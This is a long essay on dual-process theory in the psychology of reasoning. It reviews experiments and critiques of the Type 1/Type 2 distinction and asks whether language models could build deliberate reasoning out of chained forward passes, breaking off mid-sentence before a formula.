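# Type 1 and Type 2 reasoning, and whether AI systems can build the second from the first

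## The question and the background it needs

Dual-process theory is the view, common in the psychology of reasoning, that people think in two ways. One is quick and automatic. The other is slow, takes effort and relies on working memory, which holds and manipulates a small amount of information for a short time during a task. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists add that slow thinking consists of quick operations run one after another, rather than a separate mechanism. This matters for artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something that looks much like quick thinking. If slow thinking is a sequence of quick operations, a fairly small change to such a model might enable it to do both.

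The standard illustration is the bat and ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Almost everyone is tempted to answer 10 cents. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick first mentioned the problem in a 2002 chapter. In a passage quoted in the essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, they explain the temptation by saying that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and that ten cents is about the right size for the answer. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05, which is 5 cents.

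Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, offers several clues that 10 cents comes to mind first, even for people who get the problem right. On paper, people often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents next to it, but never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did much better on a version with awkward numbers (a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more), where no answer comes readily to mind. Frederick combined the bat-and-ball problem with two others of the same sort in a three-question test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them undergraduates. A third got nothing right, and 17 percent got all three.

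Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions*, ran 59 further studies with 72,310 participants and found that people often keep the wrong answer despite whatever reflection an experimenter can induce. There is also a dispute about whether 10 cents is an intuition at all. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, a 2020 paper that classifies mental processes by the pattern of errors they leave, treats it as a wrong calculation, arguing that people going by feel would not nearly all give exactly the same figure. That is a fair point, but a calculation can also be so well practised that it is almost automatic, as subtracting a dollar from $1.10 surely is.

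The correct solution also shows why someone might suspect that slow reasoning has quick steps inside it, though one example proves nothing general. An educated adult can subtract $1.00 from $1.10, halve the ten cents, and see that $1.05 and 5 cents make $1.10, each more or less instantly. The effort seems to go into keeping the condition about the difference in mind and not stopping after the subtraction.

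### From two systems to two types

The contrast between intuition and deliberation is ancient, but as a theory of reasoning tested in experiments it dates from the 1970s and 1980s. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, 2013) cites among the theory's origins a 1975 paper that Evans wrote with Peter Wason, his former doctoral supervisor. Researchers studying learning and social behaviour developed similar theories, at first independently, and each group used its own pair of labels, such as implicit and explicit, impulsive and reflective, or heuristic and analytic. In 1999 Stanovich proposed the names System 1 and System 2 so as not to favour anyone's theory. Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made those names familiar far outside psychology.

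By that time Stanovich and Evans were already giving up the terms "System 1" and "System 2". They objected partly because the phrase "dual systems" is ambiguous. Some authors use it to mean two minds in one head, an old one that we share with animals and a new one that is distinctively human, while others mean little more than two kinds of processing. The phrase also suggests that there are exactly two systems, which is more than most theorists want to claim. "System 1" was the more misleading term, because the quick processes include inborn modules, habits and skills that have become automatic through practice, and these need not all share a mechanism or a place in the brain. Evans and Stanovich therefore went back to an older pair of terms, Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which distinguish two kinds of processing but leave open how many systems carry them out.

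In their usage, Type 1 processing is autonomous and does not depend on working memory, whereas Type 2 processing depends on it and supports hypothetical thinking. Differences in speed, consciousness and other familiar features usually accompany the distinction but do not define it. *Metareasoning*, a 2025 review of research on how people monitor their own reasoning, still defines the two types in much the same way.

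The change of name affects what to look for in a language model. On the types view, Type 2 reasoning may not need a part of its own, so the question is whether the model's existing processing can come to work in the Type 2 way. Someone who thinks the two kinds of reasoning come from separate parts of the mind would instead look for a part that the model lacks.

### How a language model produces text

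A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In the usual design, each layer mixes information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "costs" can come to reflect what is being bought, and also transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program that runs the model then picks either the most likely token or a random one according to those probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

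This design has a fixed number of layers, so the model uses the same number of processing stages to produce the next token whether that token completes a nursery rhyme or states the price of the ball. A longer text gives each layer more input to process but does not add layers.

It can, however, add further passes. The program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the text is complete, so each pass can use everything the model has written so far. If a model has to give the price of the ball straight away, it must do any arithmetic within the forward pass that yields the answer, or earlier, while processing the question. If it writes out the equation first, a later pass can take "2b = 0.10" from the text and only has to halve 0.10. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. It stores information outside the model's layers, a little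 like paper for a person doing sums.

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that fix what each layer does. Training sets them. In the first and largest stage, engineers show the model an enormous amount of text and adjust the parameters so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T the quantity to reduce is

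L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model found each token likely given the ones before it. The result of this stage alone is a base model. Nothing in the formula mentions reasoning. If a page gives a wrong price for the ball, the training pushes the model towards the wrong price.

In *Against RL*, the research company Elicit quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on the usual order of training: prediction, then fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that last stage, the model produces answers, and the training strengthens those that score well on a measure of what people prefer. Karpathy called this "just barely RL", in contrast to the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing and reinforcing what won. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closer to AlphaGo's training. The model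 makes many attempts at a problem, and the training strengthens the attempts whose final answer passes an automatic check. Developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

### An early statement of the claim

People who spent time with language models noticed early that the models resembled quick thinking. *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?*, a forum essay written when GPT-2 was recent, asks "Am I just GPT-2?" Its author had found that much of his thinking was predicting the next thing he would say and then saying it. A mathematician friend agreed that most people think this way, but objected that this alone could not produce civilization, which needs some people to reason with models of the world.

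Ross Nordby described the resemblance more precisely in 2022. He posts as porby on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, where he published the essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* that year. In a comment, he granted that AI systems did not yet consistently show anything like System 2, but he doubted that a deep difference in process explained the gap. System 2, he wrote, "appears to be built out of System 1 steps." In his view, people deliberate by combining small chunks of quick intuition, with further steps to arrange the chunks and to move things in and out of working memory. Deliberation is slow, he argued, because it takes more steps and because some of them use slower storage, possibly pen and paper.

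Nordby then suggested that a System 1 step corresponds closely to the fixed amount of computation that a language model carries out at a time. The models of 2022 were poor at arranging such steps on their own, but they did far better when a user asked them to include more intermediate reasoning. He also argued from evolution that, since no low-level piece of human neural machinery seems to explain System 2, a brain that "got big in particular ways" might be enough to explain it. This is the weakest part of the comment, because "in particular ways" could include the sort of new wiring that he wanted to do without.

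A respondent in the same thread agreed that System 2 rests on System 1 and that there is probably no major difference of architecture, but drew a gloomier conclusion because they saw training as the obstacle. The respondent argued that people mostly do not learn to reason from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and that when they do meet such pairs, they must work out for themselves what connects them. Even praise has to be turned into a reward somewhere in the brain, and the brain must have learned how to do this. The process that trains a person is therefore partly a product of training. The respondent had no idea how this process stays stable and doubted that the architectures of the time could learn it at any size.

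Nordby partly agreed. He answered that training by prediction does not operate across multiple steps, so it cannot directly push a model towards deliberate thought, and a user can only draw out "a simulation of it" by changing how the model runs. He was right about the formula above, which scores one token at a time against an existing text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes that restriction, because it scores a whole attempt by its final result. It is much less clear that it resolves the deeper worry in his reply, since people still choose the problems and write the checks.

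### The argument in five premises

Nordby's comment mixes several claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The argument for a modest route to Type 2 reasoning needs five premises.

1. Type 1 and Type 2 processing differ in kind, and not just in degree.
2. In people, Type 2 reasoning consists of Type 1 operations chained through working memory. This is the composition claim, which the philosophers Keith Frankish and Peter Carruthers have defended in different versions.
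3. A forward pass is like a Type 1 operation in the respects that matter here.
4. A modest change in how people run, train or build a language model supplies whatever else Type 2 reasoning requires.
5. What the changed model then does is Type 2 reasoning, and not merely a likeness of it.

Premises 1 and 2 may be compatible. Even if slow reasoning is quick reasoning repeated many times, it may differ in kind because the steps are chained and their results stored. Long division, for example, consists largely of small multiplications and subtractions that a schoolchild recalls at once, but the child must also keep track of the columns. Nordby, who saw no deep difference in process, might reject any stronger version of premise 1. Some psychologists reject the premise outright and hold that a single kind of process explains the evidence for two. If they are right, there is no second type for a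 model to acquire, and the only open question is how much better it can get at what it already does.

The consequences also differ depending on which premise is false. If the composition claim is false, a model might still reach Type 2 reasoning by a route that no human brain takes, but the human case would no longer be a reason to expect that route to be short. If premise 3 is false, a chain of forward passes might still solve problems, but the analogy with human thought would not explain its success. Premise 5 hardly came up in the 2022 exchange, although the word "simulation" suggests that Nordby saw the gap. A high test score does less to settle this premise than any of the others.

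### What could count as modest

Premise 4 depends on the word "modest", which people use in at least four senses. A change might be modest because it alters few parameters, needs little new data, takes little computing power, or adds no new kind of component to the model.

A change to a model can be small by one measure and large by another. Asking a model to work step by step alters no parameters and needs no data, but every extra token requires another forward pass, so the extra computation comes during use rather than training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can adjust every parameter and take a great deal of computing power, but it needs few worked solutions from people because the model generates its own attempts. Adding a loop that sends a model's internal numbers back through the same layers changes the design, but may add hardly any parameters. The size of a change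 also depends on what it is compared with. A training run can be small next to the original training on text and still cost more than most universities can afford.

The composition claim directly supports only one of the four senses. It concerns what Type 2 reasoning consists of, so if it holds of people, and if forward passes are the right sort of link, it gives some reason to expect that a model needs no new kind of component. It implies very little about how much data, how much computing power or how many parameters the model needs. Children, for example, need years of schooling before they can set up the equation for the bat-and-ball problem, though they presumably don't grow a new part of the brain to do it.

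## What distinguishes Type 1 from Type 2 reasoning

The argument starts from the premise that Type 1 and Type 2 processing differ in kind, and testing it requires definitions of both. Psychologists were slow to agree on them. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, Evans (2008) collected twenty-two contrasts that theorists had drawn between the two, such as unconscious and conscious, old and recent in evolution, or associative and rule-based. He found that they could not all describe the same two systems. For example, theorists assigned both conditioning and fast language processing to System 1, though conditioning is ancient and common to many animals, while fast language processing is recent and human. Dependence on working memory seemed to hold up best as a contrast. Evans admitted that a sceptic might find nothing firmer in these theories than "one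 conscious working memory system and everything else."

### The definition and its usual companions

In 2013, Evans and Stanovich settled on a definition based on autonomy and working memory, treating most of the other contrasts as typical correlates. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run whenever their trigger appears and need no controlled attention. A literate adult who sees the word "ball", for example, cannot help reading it. Type 2 processing is marked by hypothetical thinking, which involves cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a representation of an imagined situation separate from that of the real one. Someone thinking of moving house can picture the new commute in detail without believing that she has moved.

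Evans had always stressed working memory, while Stanovich had stressed decoupling. They regard the two definitions as compatible because people with a large working memory capacity also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), and Stanovich takes such tests to measure how well a person can sustain decoupling. This is rather weak support, since two abilities can be correlated across people and still be different.

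Speed, consciousness, effort and correctness are correlates of the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 reasoning. Some of these correlates follow from the definition of Type 2 reasoning as dependent on working memory. Working memory is small, so anything that depends on it has to proceed more or less one step at a time, which makes it slow. But a person can also apply an explicit rule in working memory quickly and carelessly, and this is still Type 2 processing.

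Correctness is the most misleading correlate, because popular accounts often blame intuition for every mistake. Evans and Stanovich argue that whether a response is correct depends on the environment. Quick responses tend to be right when a person has practised with useful cues and nobody is trying to exploit her. They tend to be wrong when the familiar cues don't help, or when someone has arranged the cues for their own profit, as supermarkets do. Type 2 processing can also produce errors and biases.

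### Who decides to think harder?

Stanovich divides Type 2 processing into an algorithmic level and a reflective level. With the autonomous processes beneath them, these make three levels of control. The algorithmic level holds back a first response and runs through an imagined alternative. The reflective level contains the person's goals and habits of thought, and it determines whether the algorithmic level is used. A student may be able to write the equation for the bat-and-ball problem and still answer 10 cents because it never occurs to her to doubt that answer. In Stanovich's terms, her algorithmic level is adequate, and the failure is at the reflective level.

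Psychologists measure one of the two upper levels with intelligence tests, which show what a person can do when told to try. They measure the other with questionnaires about thinking dispositions, such as whether someone collects information before making up her mind or weighs the pros and cons of a choice. These dispositions vary by degree, and so does how carefully people reason. Stanovich and Evans call such variations modes of processing and place them within Type 2.

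This leaves unclear how Type 2 processing begins. If starting to deliberate required a deliberate decision, deliberation would already have to be under way. Evans has suggested that some control processes belong to neither type, which would stop the regress but add a third category to a two-type theory. Autonomous processes could instead trigger deliberation. *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts* (Nadurak, 2021) discusses an example by the psychologist Valerie Thompson, in which someone sees a bizarrely dressed person in the mail room and starts thinking, whether or not they meant to.

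A feeling of rightness may discourage people from reconsidering their first answer. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who felt confident of their first answer spent less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Evans later proposed adding this feeling to the definition of Type 1 processing. According to Nadurak, Evans worried that the term "autonomous" covers too much, including ordinary vision, which is not intuitive reasoning.

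### Belief against logic

Most of the evidence for two types of reasoning comes from problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with the correct one. In a 1983 experiment, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed necessarily from their premises. They independently varied whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. One argument, slightly reworded, was that nothing addictive is cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, and so some addictive things are not cigarettes.

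The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and there were also cheap cigarettes that weren't addictive, both premises would hold and the conclusion would be false. To see this, a reader has to imagine a world she knows isn't real, which requires the kind of decoupling Stanovich has in mind.

Evans and Stanovich give the share of people who accepted each argument as valid, combined over three experiments:

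| Conclusion | Valid? | Believable? | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | Yes | No | 56% |
| Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No | Yes | 71% |
| Some millionaires are not rich people | No | No | 10% |

On simple averages, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. Believability raised acceptance more for invalid arguments (61 points) than for valid ones (33 points).

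On its own, this result shows only that two things influence the answer. A single process could weigh both, as Evans and Stanovich accept. Their case depends on experiments that interfere with one type of processing and leave the other alone.

### Three kinds of evidence

Some experimenters limit people's time or make them hold something else in memory while they reason, which should hamper Type 2 processing but spare Type 1. In the belief bias studies that Evans and Stanovich cite, people under time pressure or memory load judged logic less accurately and followed belief more. If the burden had only made the task harder, people might have guessed more, which would have weakened the influence of both logic and belief. Belief has less influence when experimenters insist that people reason strictly from the premises, and people of higher cognitive ability suppress it only when given such instructions.

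Differences between people are a second kind of evidence. In a task that Peter Wason devised, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 can break the rule. Around 10 percent of people choose these two, while many choose A and 3, the symbols that the rule mentions.

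People who score well on intelligence tests solve the task more often, as expected if it requires Type 2 processing, though any hard problem might show this correlation. Stronger evidence is that the correlation largely disappears when the experimenter gives the cards certain realistic contents, so that everyday knowledge points to the right choice. The logical form of the problem is unchanged, but people no longer need abstract reasoning to solve it.

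The third kind of evidence is brain imaging. When belief and logic conflict, researchers see activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which they take to register conflict. Parts of the right prefrontal cortex, which researchers connect with executive control, are more active when people give the logical answer. Evans and Stanovich also cite the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman, who argues that if a single mechanism produced both quick and deliberate thinking, deliberate thinking might show up as stronger activity in the regions that handle quick thinking. The studies he reviews find activity in different regions instead.

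Imaging seems to me the least decisive of the three, because two regions can differ in activity without working in fundamentally different ways. The imaging results also don't separate the two types neatly. Evans mentions work by Vinod Goel that traces belief bias itself to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain that is most developed in modern humans.

Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) object more generally to inferring two processes from such patterns. They argue that this inference usually relies on strong assumptions, and that much of the support for dual processes in reasoning disappears under more realistic ones. They recommend state-trace analysis, which tests whether a single hidden quantity could produce all the results. For example, suppose that the amount of effort a person puts in, z, determines both her logical accuracy f(z), which rises with z, and her belief bias g(z),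 which falls with z. Memory load lowers z, so accuracy drops and bias grows.

The pattern that seemed to favour two types rules out guessing, but it does not rule out a single process that runs with more or less effort. If one quantity were enough to explain the results, a plot of accuracy against bias across all conditions would give points along one falling curve. An experimenter needs points that no such curve can fit before claiming a second quantity, and would then need a further argument that the two quantities belong to different kinds of process. Failing to find such points would not refute dual-process theory, since two separate processes could rise and fall together.

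### The critics and the replies

In 2009 the psychologists Keren and Schul complained that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and that the supposed features of each system often don't occur together. Keren later argued that if a feature such as control varies continuously, there is no obvious place to draw the line between the types, and the theory becomes untestable. Learning to drive seems to be a good example of such continuous variation. A beginner has to control everything deliberately, and over months and years the same actions gradually need less attention.

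Evans and Stanovich reply that one property is enough to separate two types, provided that one type always has it and the other never does. The other features may then be present or absent, and the continuous variation that critics point to belongs to modes of Type 2 processing. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that all the features occur together, but a weaker one for working memory itself, which Keren considers a matter of degree. Evans and Stanovich wrote that Type 1 processes make "minimal demands" on working memory, which implies that they make some.

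Nadurak tries to repair the definition by making conscious control the dividing property. He also classifies single acts of combining two pieces of information instead of whole processes, so one inference can contain acts of both types without contradiction. He answers the driving example by saying that control varies only among controlled acts, while autonomous acts have none. This line is clear, but so is the line between people with no money and people with some, and it would be odd to conclude that money comes in two kinds. Nadurak compares his division to the one between vertebrates and invertebrates, but biologists find that one useful largely because animals with a backbone share many other traits.

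In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued instead that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, sometimes the same ones, so a single theory can cover both. On their account, belief bias is a conflict between rules. They also pointed out that six independent yes-or-no features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but a strict two-type theory permits only two of them.

Evans and Stanovich say that hardly any theory in psychology could meet that standard, and that they know of nobody who claimed the features always go together. They accept that any process a computer can model can be described as following rules, but deny that this settles anything about mechanisms. They are surely right, since a pocket calculator and a person with a pencil may follow the same rule for multiplication without working in the same way. They also point out that most people who solve such problems can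 explain how, whereas nobody, to their knowledge, has ever given belief bias as the reason for a wrong answer. People who choose A and 3 in the card task defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the rule. A defender of a single process might answer that people have poor access to their low-effort rules, and the verbal reports alone don't exclude that.

Melnikoff and Bargh made the most sweeping attack in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They argue that nobody has shown that four features of a process (whether it is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient) cluster into two types, and that assuming they do holds back research. Nadurak reports one of their examples, the bat-and-ball problem. The wrong answer comes to mind uncontrollably, which is typical of Type 1, but it does so while the person is intentionally trying to solve the problem, which is supposed to be typical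 of Type 2.

Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson (2018) replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* that the attack targeted a "list-of-features view" that current theorists had already rejected. They wrote that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy.

In their rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh argued that hardly any other supporters of the theory had given up the assumption, and they quoted passages in which four of the five authors themselves described Type 1 processes as fast and Type 2 processes as slow. They also argued that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions, so a theory built on it is not a theory.

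I think this last argument goes a little too far. Anyone who says that a task needs working memory is already predicting that people will do it worse while remembering a string of digits, whatever the task's speed. But such predictions only divide tasks into two groups. They don't show that the tasks within each group have much else in common, and the original typology was interesting because it implied that they would. Sherman and Klein (2023), commenting on more recent work by De Neys, conclude that researchers have to test how far a process has the features of either system, which seems the right approach to the correlates.

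So a weak version of premise 1 is easier to defend than a strong one. The experiments with memory load give good reason to think that people need spare working memory to solve some problems well, and that other responses need very little. They do not establish the strong version, that two different kinds of mechanism are involved. The weak version may be enough for the argument about machines, because it still identifies something that people do much better with working memory than without it. It is also compatible with the composition claim.

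### Trying the definition on hard cases

Nadurak contrasts 2 × 2 with 2 × 22,341. Most adults have memorised the answer to the first, so it comes to mind automatically. Few have memorised 44,682, so they have to work it out while keeping track of the digits. Answering the first is therefore Type 1 processing, even though the content is abstract and the answer is exactly right, and answering the second is Type 2. For someone who had memorised the larger product, both would be Type 1. The type depends on how a particular person arrives at an answer, so no list of "Type 2 problems" can be fully reliable.

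Skilled typing is harder to classify. An experienced typist doesn't think about where the letters are, and Evans and Stanovich count skills practised to this point as Type 1. Yet they also describe Type 1 processes as mandatory once the trigger appears, and a typist can look at a printed page without typing it. Evidently the sight of the page is not the whole trigger, and she must also intend to type. Nadurak separates how an act starts from how it proceeds, which is useful here because a deliberate decision can start a long run of autonomous keystrokes. Choosing what to write would usually still be Type 2.

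When a chess master glances at a position, a move comes to mind quickly and with little effort, thanks to years of practice, and it is often good. This fits Type 1. If she then imagines playing the move and works out how her opponent could answer, she has to keep the imagined board separate from the real one, which is the decoupling that characterizes Type 2. Correctness doesn't distinguish the two types, since a beginner's laborious analysis is usually worse than the master's glance.

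The last case is a wrong rule that someone follows carefully. A pupil adds ½ and ⅓ by adding the tops and then the bottoms, and gets ⅖. He works slowly, consciously and with effort, and he has to remember one sum while he does the other. By the test of working memory this is Type 2 processing, although the answer is wrong. (It is even smaller than the ½ he started with, which a more reflective pupil might have noticed.)

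Decoupling is harder to find in what the pupil does, because he isn't supposing anything contrary to fact. Evans and Stanovich describe decoupling as a feature of all working memory tasks, so they would presumably count his half-finished result as a secondary representation. In that case, "decoupling" covers much more than telling supposition from belief. If the result doesn't count, then one of their two marks of Type 2 processing can be present without the other, and one has to say which of them matters. Nadurak also suspects that the definition uses two criteria where it should use one.

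### What could carry over to a machine

Every forward pass of a language model is autonomous in the sense that it starts whenever the program supplies an input, and the model cannot prevent it. This includes passes in the middle of a long and careful solution, so autonomy does little to distinguish a model's quick answers from its slow ones.

The concept of working memory applies to AI systems only if we define it by its function. No program has the human system, with its particular capacity and its ties to a person's other abilities. But a program could well have a temporary store of information that some tasks need and others don't. Experimenters could look for such a store much as psychologists do with people, by removing it or filling it with irrelevant material and seeing which tasks the program does worse on.

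An experimenter can test a model for the outward signs of decoupling by giving it arguments like the one about cigarettes. If the model accepts whichever conclusions agree with its training text, it is failing in a recognisable way. If it works out what follows from premises that its training text contradicts, it has at least the outward part of the ability. Good answers alone would not show whether it also keeps the supposition separate internally.

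Most of the correlates are of little use for AI systems. A program's speed depends on its hardware as well as the number of steps it takes, and a correlation with intelligence scores describes differences between people. Consciousness raises a much harder problem, but Evans and Stanovich leave it out of their definition, partly because they think both types can have conscious and nonconscious aspects.

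Stanovich's reflective level is more promising. He and Evans observe that high-level goal states like those it contains are common in the agents that AI researchers build, though they cite a 2003 paper and almost certainly weren't thinking of language models. Training might give a language model this kind of high-level control, or the user might supply it by prompting the model to slow down and check, in which case the user would be the one deciding to think harder.

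## How intuition and deliberation interact in people

A person's intuition about a problem may favour a different answer from the one they reach by thinking it through. Psychologists who accept two types of processing disagree about what happens then, and especially about what makes a person start deliberating. This question also matters for the composition claim, because something has to start and stop a chain of quick operations.

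### Three models

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) describes a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. The small tray offers a better chance of winning, 10 percent compared with 9 percent, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles.

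In the parallel model, which the psychologists Seymour Epstein and Steven Sloman proposed in the 1990s, a person begins both kinds of processing at once. She notices the numbers of red marbles while she works out the proportions, and the two results compete. In the default-interventionist model, which Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich favour, she first leans towards the large tray and chooses it unless she deliberates and overrides the intuition. In hybrid models, Type 1 processing gives her several intuitions of different strengths, perhaps a strong one from the number of red marbles and a weaker one from the proportions. She deliberates if the strengths are too close.

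De Neys thinks the parallel model would have people waste effort by deliberating even when intuition would give them the same answer. The model also faces a dilemma, because if people wait for the slow process before acting, they lose the advantage of the quick one, and if they don't wait, they can't tell whether the two disagree.

Default intervention predicts that, on problems with a tempting wrong answer, people who end up right will usually have started out wrong. This is easier to test, but as Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?*, for a long time there was little direct evidence either way. People take longer to give correct answers than tempting wrong ones, and they make more mistakes when they have only two seconds. But both would also be true if the people who succeeded had deliberated from the start and never considered the wrong answer. Frederick's observation that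 people crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 is more direct evidence, but he didn't report how many did this.

### Two answers to the same problem

Valerie Thompson and two colleagues introduced a more direct method in 2011, in which people answer each problem twice. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used it with variants of the bat-and-ball problem. In one variant, an office has 150 pens and pencils and 100 more pens than pencils. A trial went like this:

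1. The first sentence of the problem appeared for two seconds.
2. A grid of nine squares, four of them marked with crosses, appeared for two seconds, and the participant had to memorise the pattern.
3. The whole problem appeared, and she had eight seconds to type the first answer that came to mind.
4. She rated her confidence from 0 to 100 percent and picked the memorised pattern out of four.
5. The problem appeared again. This time she had no time limit and no pattern to remember, and she gave a final answer and another confidence rating.

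The deadline and the pattern are meant to hinder Type 2 processing during the first answer. The researchers discarded trials in which someone missed the deadline or picked the wrong pattern. Earlier tests had shown that people need about eight seconds, the length of the deadline, just to read the problem and type something. Without a time limit, people who solve the bat-and-ball problem typically take more than thirty seconds.

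Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with two other kinds of problem. One kind asks, for example, whether a strong person picked from a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers is more likely to be a boxer or an engineer. The description suggests a boxer, but the group has far more engineers. The other kind consisted of short arguments in which belief and logic could conflict. Each participant solved eight problems of each kind, half of them without a conflict.

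The experiments differed in how hard they made it to deliberate before the first answer. The 101 people in the first experiment were only told to answer as fast as possible. The 104 people in the second had three seconds. Bago and De Neys chose that limit after 52 other people took an average of 2.9 seconds for one kind of problem and 2.6 for the other just to read it and click on something. The third experiment used a memory task instead of a deadline, and the fourth used both.

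In four experiments by Bago and De Neys, people often gave the correct answer straight away and with high confidence. If they had still been deliberating, correct first answers should have become rarer as the restrictions on deliberation grew tighter, but the results hardly varied across the experiments. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reported seven further studies, this time on the bat-and-ball problem, and again questioned whether good reasoners mainly correct their intuitions.

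Boissin and colleagues summarise both papers and several later ones as showing that most correct final answers followed a correct first answer. In their own four groups, before any training, 56, 79, 78 and 48 percent of correct final answers had been correct from the start. These percentages vary so much because few answers were correct. Both the first and final answers were wrong in 81 to 94 percent of trials, and people corrected a wrong first answer in only 1 to 8 percent.

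In the usual story about the bat-and-ball problem, a careful person catches her own mistake, but this is uncommon. Whether the correct first answers were intuitions is less certain. De Neys grants that no experiment can exclude every trace of deliberation, because the theory doesn't specify how much time or memory deliberation requires. But he replies that defenders of default intervention relied on the same kinds of time and memory restrictions for their own evidence, and that making the restrictions stricter usually doesn't change the results.

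That is a reasonable reply to those defenders, but it doesn't settle what people do in the eight seconds. Someone who knows the trick could subtract, halve and type in that time, so her answer might come from very brief deliberation rather than a single intuition. Meyer and Frederick (2023) also reassess the evidence for intuitive solutions and remain unconvinced that most correct answers to the problem are intuitive.

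In separate research, Simon Handley and colleagues asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable. The participants had no reason to consider logic, but they were slower and made more mistakes when the argument's logic conflicted with the conclusion's believability. This looks like an automatic response to logic. In a later paper, *Logical Intuition Is Not Really About Logic*, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022) investigated whether people respond instead to some other feature of an argument's structure that happens to go along with validity. Such an intuition would still compete with belief, as the hybrid model requires, but it would depend on that feature rather than on a quick inference.

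### Better intuitions or better corrections?

People who do well on intelligence tests also do better on problems like these, and Evans and Stanovich count this as evidence that the problems require Type 2 processing. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) suggested that able people might also differ from others in their Type 1 processing. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) compared the two explanations in a pair of two-response studies and found that cognitive capacity predicted correct first answers better than it predicted the correction of wrong ones.

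This weakens the argument from intelligence but doesn't reverse it. Able people may have good intuitions about such problems because they have deliberated about similar ones at school. The evidence from deadlines and memory load also looks weaker now. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which such restrictions lowered accuracy from 62 to 52 percent across a wide range of problems. Deliberation evidently helps, but people still solved most of the problems they would have solved without the restrictions.

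Meyer and Frederick tried to make people correct their mistakes. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces one of their versions, in which the bat and ball cost $110 together and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. It ends by asking people to consider whether the answer could be $5. Most people still answered $10. Meyer and Frederick even tried a version that told people the answer was $5 and asked them to enter the number 5.

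Meyer and Frederick divide the people who answer 10 cents into the "careless", who change to 5 cents on hearing that 10 is wrong, and the "hopeless", who can't or won't work out the right answer even then. Only the careless fit the default-interventionist account well, since they had the ability but didn't use it. More deliberation would not have been enough for the hopeless. Meyer and Frederick suspect that quick processes often corrupt the slow ones that are supposed to check them. For example, someone checking the answer of 10 cents may confirm that $1.00 and 10 cents make $1.10 and stop there.

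### What starts and stops deliberation

A common proposal for what triggers deliberation is that Type 2 processing monitors a person's intuitions and steps in when its own answer conflicts with them. De Neys objects that this is circular, because the person would have to deliberate first to detect the conflict.

De Neys doesn't think the usual repairs help. If a little easy deliberation is enough to reveal the conflict, it must already have produced something close to the right answer, and effortful deliberation no longer has a special role. A third system that compares the other two would still have to wait for the slow one to produce an answer. One could also say that people never switch to deliberation on their own, but only when they have no intuition or somebody tells them to. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but it doesn't account for people who reject a tempting answer without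 help.

De Neys traces all these difficulties to an assumption he calls exclusivity, that only deliberation can produce some answers. If intuition can also suggest the correct answer, however weakly, then intuitions can conflict with each other, and a person can notice the conflict before she deliberates. He proposes that conflicting intuitions produce uncertainty, which is greatest when they are about equally strong. Once uncertainty passes a threshold, she starts to deliberate. The strengths of the intuitions keep changing while she deliberates, and when one has become clearly stronger, uncertainty falls below the threshold and she stops.

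With two intuitions whose strengths I₁ and I₂ lie between 0 and 1, a simple way to write the uncertainty is

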